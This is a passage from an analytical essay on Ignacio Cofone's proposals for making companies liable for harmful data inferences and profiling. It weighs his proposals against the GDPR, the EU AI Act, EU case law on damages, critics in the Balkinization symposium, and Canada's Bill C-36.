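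So Cofone's claim holds only for some inferences. The law covers many conclusions about an identified person, especially those that concern a listed trait or lead to a refusal. It is much weaker on unlisted traits, patterns learned from a group, and conclusions the person never discovers.

### Three models and two blind spots

In a more recent talk, Cofone extends the criticism from privacy law to AI regulation in general. Quercia summarizes the argument in *Three Models of AI Regulation*, an announcement of the talk. The individual rights model, of which the GDPR is the main example, lets people see, question and object to the use of their data. The risk-tiered model of the EU's AI Act sorts systems by their expected danger before anyone uses them. The public infrastructure model treats AI like a utility, with public registers and mandatory audits. Cofone contends that all three miss cumulative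 harm and leave the "inference lifecycle" ungoverned, however well officials enforce them.

Cumulative harm arises when thousands of outputs, each too minor to complain about, add up to a serious injury. Suppose a hiring tool gives women over 50 a 9 percent chance of an interview and equally qualified men a 10 percent chance. A woman who applies for 40 jobs can expect 3.6 interviews instead of 4, and will never notice the difference. Over 100,000 applications, women over 50 lose 1,000 interviews. Zeide similarly describes algorithms that close off opportunities people never learn about.

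The individual rights model handles this badly, because nobody affected knows she has a complaint. It is less clear that the other two models must fail, since a competent audit would compare interview rates and find the gap. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, and *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) notes that the assessment covers groups as well as individuals. Cofone praises Article 27 in his white paper because it applies before any decision about a particular person. His criticism is strongest when the harm is spread over many organizations. Each of a hundred employers could judge a gap of one percentage point too small to matter, but women who apply to all of them would face that gap every time.

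The "inference lifecycle" appears to mean everything that happens to a conclusion, from the training of the model, through the conclusion's storage and reuse, to the final decision. Cofone complains that regulators oversee the data but not how companies produce inferences from it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes what closer attention might involve. At each stage, someone would ask whether information had become possible to extract, infer or use in a new context, and each company would be responsible according to its part in making that possible. In the wearables case, that could make the developer who linked bus driving to heart disease responsible along with the insurer who set the price.

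Several existing rules cover how inferences are made. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because people could not understand or contest its outputs and the government had not shown that the system was necessary and proportionate. The British government's standard for public registers requires departments to record a tool's outputs and human review as well as its input data. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published their own registers since 2020. But these registers cover governments, so Tom could not use them to learn anything about his insurer.

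The AI Act is the most important exception to Cofone's claim. According to a commentary cited in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), only the capability to infer separates AI from ordinary software in the Act's definition. The Act bans some inferences. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use a profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, or use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation. The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems on testing, bias and the assumptions behind measurements, all of which bear on how a model reaches its conclusions.

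But the bans are narrow, and do not stop a music service from inferring its listeners' moods from their playlists. The first bans took effect on February 2, 2025, but legislators have postponed the wider duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Jarroba's *AI Regulation*. That list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which Cofone uses as examples. Until then, an insurer in the EU has no duty under the Act to assess how its model affects bus drivers in their fifties.

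## What would Cofone change in the regulation of profiling and prediction?

Cofone wants companies to be liable for the harm their data practices cause, even when they have followed every rule. Legislators cannot list every harmful inference in advance, because the harm often depends on what a company infers later and how it uses the result. Cofone compares this to driving. Drivers must keep their lights and mirrors working and obey the speed limit, but a driver who does all this and still hits a cyclist through carelessness must pay for the injury. In privacy law, by contrast, he argues that a company that drafts its policies well and completes the required paperwork may owe nothing for the harm it causes.

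Cofone's proposal is stricter than the comparison suggests, because the driver pays only if she was careless. For consequential harms, such as financial loss or discrimination, he wants strict liability, meaning a company pays however careful it was. Zeide explains that Cofone draws on environmental law and product liability. In both fields, a company controls how likely an accident is and how bad it will be, while potential victims can do little to protect themselves.

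Cofone proposes a separate liability for privacy harm, the exploitation of someone's information, even if it causes no further injury. The claimant would still have to show exploitation, so the inference alone would not be enough. Cofone (2023) argues in *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* that the amount of liability should depend on the victim's harm, not on how badly the company behaved or what it foresaw.

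Many of these claims would be too small to bring alone, so Cofone also supports class actions, in which one case covers everyone a practice has harmed. Regulators would also fine companies, order audits and ban some high-risk practices.

### Liability without a broken rule

The plan may not separate liability from rule-breaking as fully as the driving comparison suggests. Pasquale (2024), in *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, quotes three routes to court from Cofone's book: suing over a breach of a privacy statute, over a breach of data security law, or under a country's general law of civil wrongs. Only the last could be used against a company that had complied with every statute.

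Cofone narrows the gap by writing some statutory duties as broad standards, which courts can later apply to practices that legislators did not foresee. One such standard, data minimization, requires a company to use the least data that will achieve its purpose. Another, privacy by design, requires it to build in protection from the start. In his 2025 reply to critics, Cofone says breaching either standard could lead to liability when regulators could not have anticipated the harm but a court can verify the breach afterwards.

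Cofone's 2020 report for Canada's privacy commissioner offers a test for the design standard, borrowed from the risk-utility test in product liability law. A system fails if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving out that alternative made the system unreasonably risky. The test covers risks that a company could have foreseen even though legislators did not. But a company does not fail the test over an inference that nobody could have predicted, and the unpredictability of inferences is Cofone's main complaint about consent.

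### Ana and Tom in court

Ana wore the insurer's fitness band. Tom refused it but pays more because of what the insurer learned from others. If the insurer introduced the band to reward exercise, step counts would have been enough. Under this approach, a court could therefore find that collecting heart rate and sleep data breached data minimization, even if no rule mentioned either. Ana's lawyer could also point to an alternative design in which her phone calculates an exercise score from the band's data and sends the insurer only the score. With that design, the insurer could not have trained its model on her heart rate.

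Tom would sue for the extra premium, which is a consequential harm. Under strict liability, he would have to prove that the model caused the increase and by how much, but not that the insurer was careless. If his premium rose by $50 a month and the model accounted for $20 of that, his claim would be worth $240 a year. To prove the $20, he would need the insurer's pricing records and an expert to recalculate his premium without the band data. That is far too expensive for one bus driver, but the same evidence would support the claims of every driver in the group.

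The insurer would reply that the new price is accurate. If an accurate price can still be a harm, the insurer must refund every increase the model produces, and strict liability in effect bans using the model to raise premiums. If it can't, Tom gets nothing unless he can show an error or unlawful discrimination. Cofone uses higher premiums for whole groups as an example of harm, but he does not say which result he wants.

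Ana pays the higher premium too, so she could join Tom's claim. She could also sue for privacy harm without showing financial loss or distress. She would have to prove exploitation, perhaps by arguing that the insurer used a reward program to find reasons to charge its customers more. The insurer would answer that she received a discount and that insurers have always priced by risk. Cofone's definition covers a loss of privacy that comes through other people's data, so Tom could bring a privacy claim as well, which would improve his position even if the claim were doubtful.

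### What is a privacy harm worth?

A court can calculate an extra premium, but an unwanted inference has no known price, so Cofone suggests valuing it with methods that courts already use for other harms. The first method treats privacy harm as an injury to dignity, because the company has used a person merely as a means to its own ends. He thinks this method suits continental Europe. As a benchmark, he uses awards from the European Court of Human Rights, which granted damages of this kind in about two thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation, at an average of €16,000 per person.

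The other method measures how much distress a reasonable person would have suffered, regardless of how Ana herself reacted. It may suit common law countries such as Britain better. Courts in some of these countries have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress.

Neither figure is easy to apply to profiling. The €16,000 comes from claims against governments, usually brought by people who thought their case serious enough to take to an international court. Paying that sum to all 20,000 people who wore the band would cost the insurer €320 million. The $100,000 is close to a ceiling and is a poor guide to a typical award. In his 2020 report, Cofone suggested a much lower range of C$100 to C$10,000 for each breach of the statute, or C$2 million to C$200 million for a group of that size. He admitted that the cap would often be too low to make an individual claim worthwhile.

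Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that existing awards are a good guide. A well-known model received £3,500 in Britain after photographers caught her leaving a drug rehabilitation clinic, which Pasquale considers too little to compensate her or to deter a newspaper. He also describes how the US insurer Aetna sent letters whose envelope windows revealed that about 12,000 people took HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million, or roughly $1,400 each if divided equally, but everyone was to receive at least $500, and people who had suffered more could claim up to $20,000. Pasquale supposes that one person in a thousand lost a family or a job, at a cost of $1 million or more. Fully compensating those 12 or so people would take about $12 million, most of the settlement.

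Cofone asks when everyone in a class should receive the same amount and when the worst affected should get more. His distinction between harms provides a good answer. Everyone would receive an equal sum for the privacy harm, and those who suffered further injuries would claim for them separately, much as in the Aetna settlement. But a court could not use the distinction to decide whether the equal sum should be $500 or €16,000. Cofone replies that regulators can deter companies with fines without valuing anyone's harm. This helps with deterrence, but it does not solve the problem of how much to compensate people.

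### What courts in the EU already compensate

The leading European case on intangible harm concerns an inference. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and concluded that one man probably sympathized with a particular party. He was offended and sued for €1,000, although the postal service had not passed the conclusion on to anyone. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the CJEU ruled that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is too slight.

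A claimant must therefore prove a breach, some damage and a causal link between them, as the law firm CMS explains in *CJEU on the GDPR*. The CJEU has since interpreted damage fairly broadly. In C-655/23, a job applicant sued a bank that had disclosed his failed salary negotiations. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the court held that worry or anger can be enough if he proves that he felt it. The law firm A&O Shearman adds that the seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount of compensation, which matches Cofone's view. *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (March 2026) extended compensation to people harmed by a refusal to let them see their data. That could help people when a company refuses to tell them what it has inferred about them.

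National courts still disagree about whether losing control of one's data is damage in itself. Germany's highest civil court held in November 2025 that it is, in a case about music streaming data published on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a German appeal court rejected a claim over unwanted marketing because the claimant had shown no concrete negative consequence. Allnutt and Becker (2026) describe a similarly mixed record across Europe.

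Cofone would go further than the CJEU. He would allow some claims without a breach and measure distress by what a reasonable person would feel. The second change may matter more for inferences, because claimants would no longer have to prove their own distress. Someone who never learns of an inference cannot prove that it upset her, and 20,000 people cannot easily prove in one case that each of them was annoyed.

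### Harms that nobody notices in time

In December 2024 the legal blog Balkinization held a symposium on Cofone's book, and several contributors doubted that lawsuits could achieve what he wants. Bietti (2024), in *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, objects that litigation is slow, costly and likely to leave the most vulnerable people without a remedy. Zeide adds that hidden exclusion is hard to detect afterwards, since people who were never shown a job advertisement don't know to sue over it.

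Cofone largely agrees with the critics. He adds the example of hiring software that gradually narrows a group's opportunities without rejecting an obviously qualified candidate, and he calls ex ante rules "essential" in such cases. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which he also cites, supports the critics' view. It automatically matched tax and welfare records and sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. According to Cofone's white paper, a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion followed, but only after documented distress and, in some cases, self-harm and death. An official inquiry found that the errors could have been detected at the design stage.

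His reply succeeds, but it gives liability a smaller role. Regulation would have to rely mainly on audits to address slow exclusion. The people affected could sue once an audit had revealed a pattern, but only if the results reached them. For public agencies, at least, he recommends publishing summaries of impact assessments and having reviewers refer any pattern of group errors for investigation.

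Bietti raises a deeper objection, that liability lets a company such as Google keep tracking people as long as it pays. She accepts that the best answer is deterrence, since large enough damages would eventually make tracking unprofitable. But deterrence is weakest where harm is hidden. If a practice costs customers $10 million and only a tenth of that loss leads to compensation, the company pays $1 million and may still profit.

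### Must a court ask what each person wanted?

Cofone argues that people cannot consent to privacy harm, just as a car buyer cannot accept the risk that the engine will catch fire. Guggenberger (2024), in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, replies that the two harms are different. Nobody wants to lose an arm in a car accident, but some people want to share intimate photos or tell the world about their sexuality. A court cannot tell whether publication harmed them without asking what they wanted, which makes consent relevant again.

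Cofone answers that a court should apply an objective standard that ignores individual preferences. This works reasonably well for inferences. Ana had no view on whether the insurer should link bus driving to heart disease, because she could not have imagined that it would, but a court can decide whether the practice was exploitative without knowing her preferences. The answer fails for disclosures, because if two people's intimate photos appear on the same website and only one of them agreed to it, no objective standard can explain why only the person who did not agree was wronged.

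Guggenberger also thinks that Cofone gives up on consent too early. An anesthesiologist explains the risks to each patient before surgery, and the law could require something similar of companies. Few could afford it, so the requirement would limit their use of data. He points to Illinois and Texas, where fairly strict consent rules for biometric data have led companies to withdraw products and pay billions of dollars. This is good evidence that consent rules can constrain companies, though they would not help Tom.

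### Who gets to decide?

Broad standards give power to whoever interprets them. Bietti asks whether Google breaches data minimization if it offers no way to opt out of tracking, and doubts that judges should decide. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Taking Power Seriously*, argues that such decisions are political. A duty to minimize data rests on the view that society should limit even innovative or lucrative uses of data, and political parties disagree about that. She thinks Cofone doesn't acknowledge these choices in his book.

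Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, is more sympathetic to liability. She notes in Balkinization (2024) that lawsuits can expose bad practices when regulators have grown too close to the companies they supervise. But she argues that institutions matter as much as the text of the law. The GDPR contains many procedural rules, yet it has force because the CJEU interprets it in light of a charter of fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act, which Cofone praises for its bans, gives individuals no right to sue.

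Cofone accepts that privacy law involves political choices, but he hopes that treating privacy as a basic social value can give those choices a firm basis and perhaps reduce some political divisions. This is his weakest reply, because two judges who both value privacy highly may still disagree about whether an insurer's pricing is exploitative. Outcomes also depend heavily on the court, as the TransUnion case shows, and liability of the kind Cofone proposes would probably achieve more in Europe than in US federal courts.

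### Justifying an inference beforehand

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, proposed a different remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It applies to high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify, feed into important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

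Ana's insurer would thus have to defend its model before it changed any premiums. This would protect people who never discover an inference and so would never sue. It would also stop many of the weak inferences that Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticize, such as diagnosing depression from the colors in someone's photos. But someone must check the company's explanation, or a careful lawyer could satisfy the requirement just by drafting a document. The two proposals can also lead to different results. If the insurer's model is relevant and reliable, it might well pass Wachter and Mittelstadt's test, but under Cofone's proposal the insurer could still have to pay for the harm.

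Cofone has since moved closer to requiring justification in advance, at least for governments. His white paper on Canada's Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, supports a test of legal authority, necessity, effectiveness and minimal intrusion. He would apply it to the inferences an institution makes as well as the data it collects. Before using a system, the institution would also have to show that the system's error rates do not differ between protected groups. Combining these checks with liability makes sense, because the checks can stop inferences that are unreliable from the start and liability can deal with those that cause harm later.

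### Canada's third attempt

In his 2020 report on PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses, Cofone recommended that inferences count as personal information and that people be able to correct inaccurate inferences and object to their use. Companies would remain responsible for accuracy and could not rely on individuals to find mistakes. He also wanted the law to cover data stripped of names, because such data still reveal patterns about groups and can harm their members. People could sue without waiting for the privacy commissioner to investigate, but they would still have to prove a breach of the statute, which makes the report more cautious than the book that followed. The commissioner drew on the report for his own recommendations, published as *A Regulatory Framework for AI*.

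Parliament has yet to pass a reform. A bill introduced in 2020 failed, and a second, introduced in June 2022, lapsed in January 2025. On June 15, 2026, the government introduced a third, Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA and recognize privacy as a fundamental right, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* that the bill would also restrict surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to decide what to charge a particular customer. This restriction would limit how companies use data as well as what they collect, as Cofone recommends, though through an ex ante rule rather than liability.

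Bill C-36 was before Parliament in September 2026, when Rijo (2026) reported a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives C$25 million or 5 percent, perhaps because different violations carry different limits. Someone other than the privacy commissioner would enforce the new law. Parliament Audit does not expect it to take effect until about 2030, ten years after Cofone's report.
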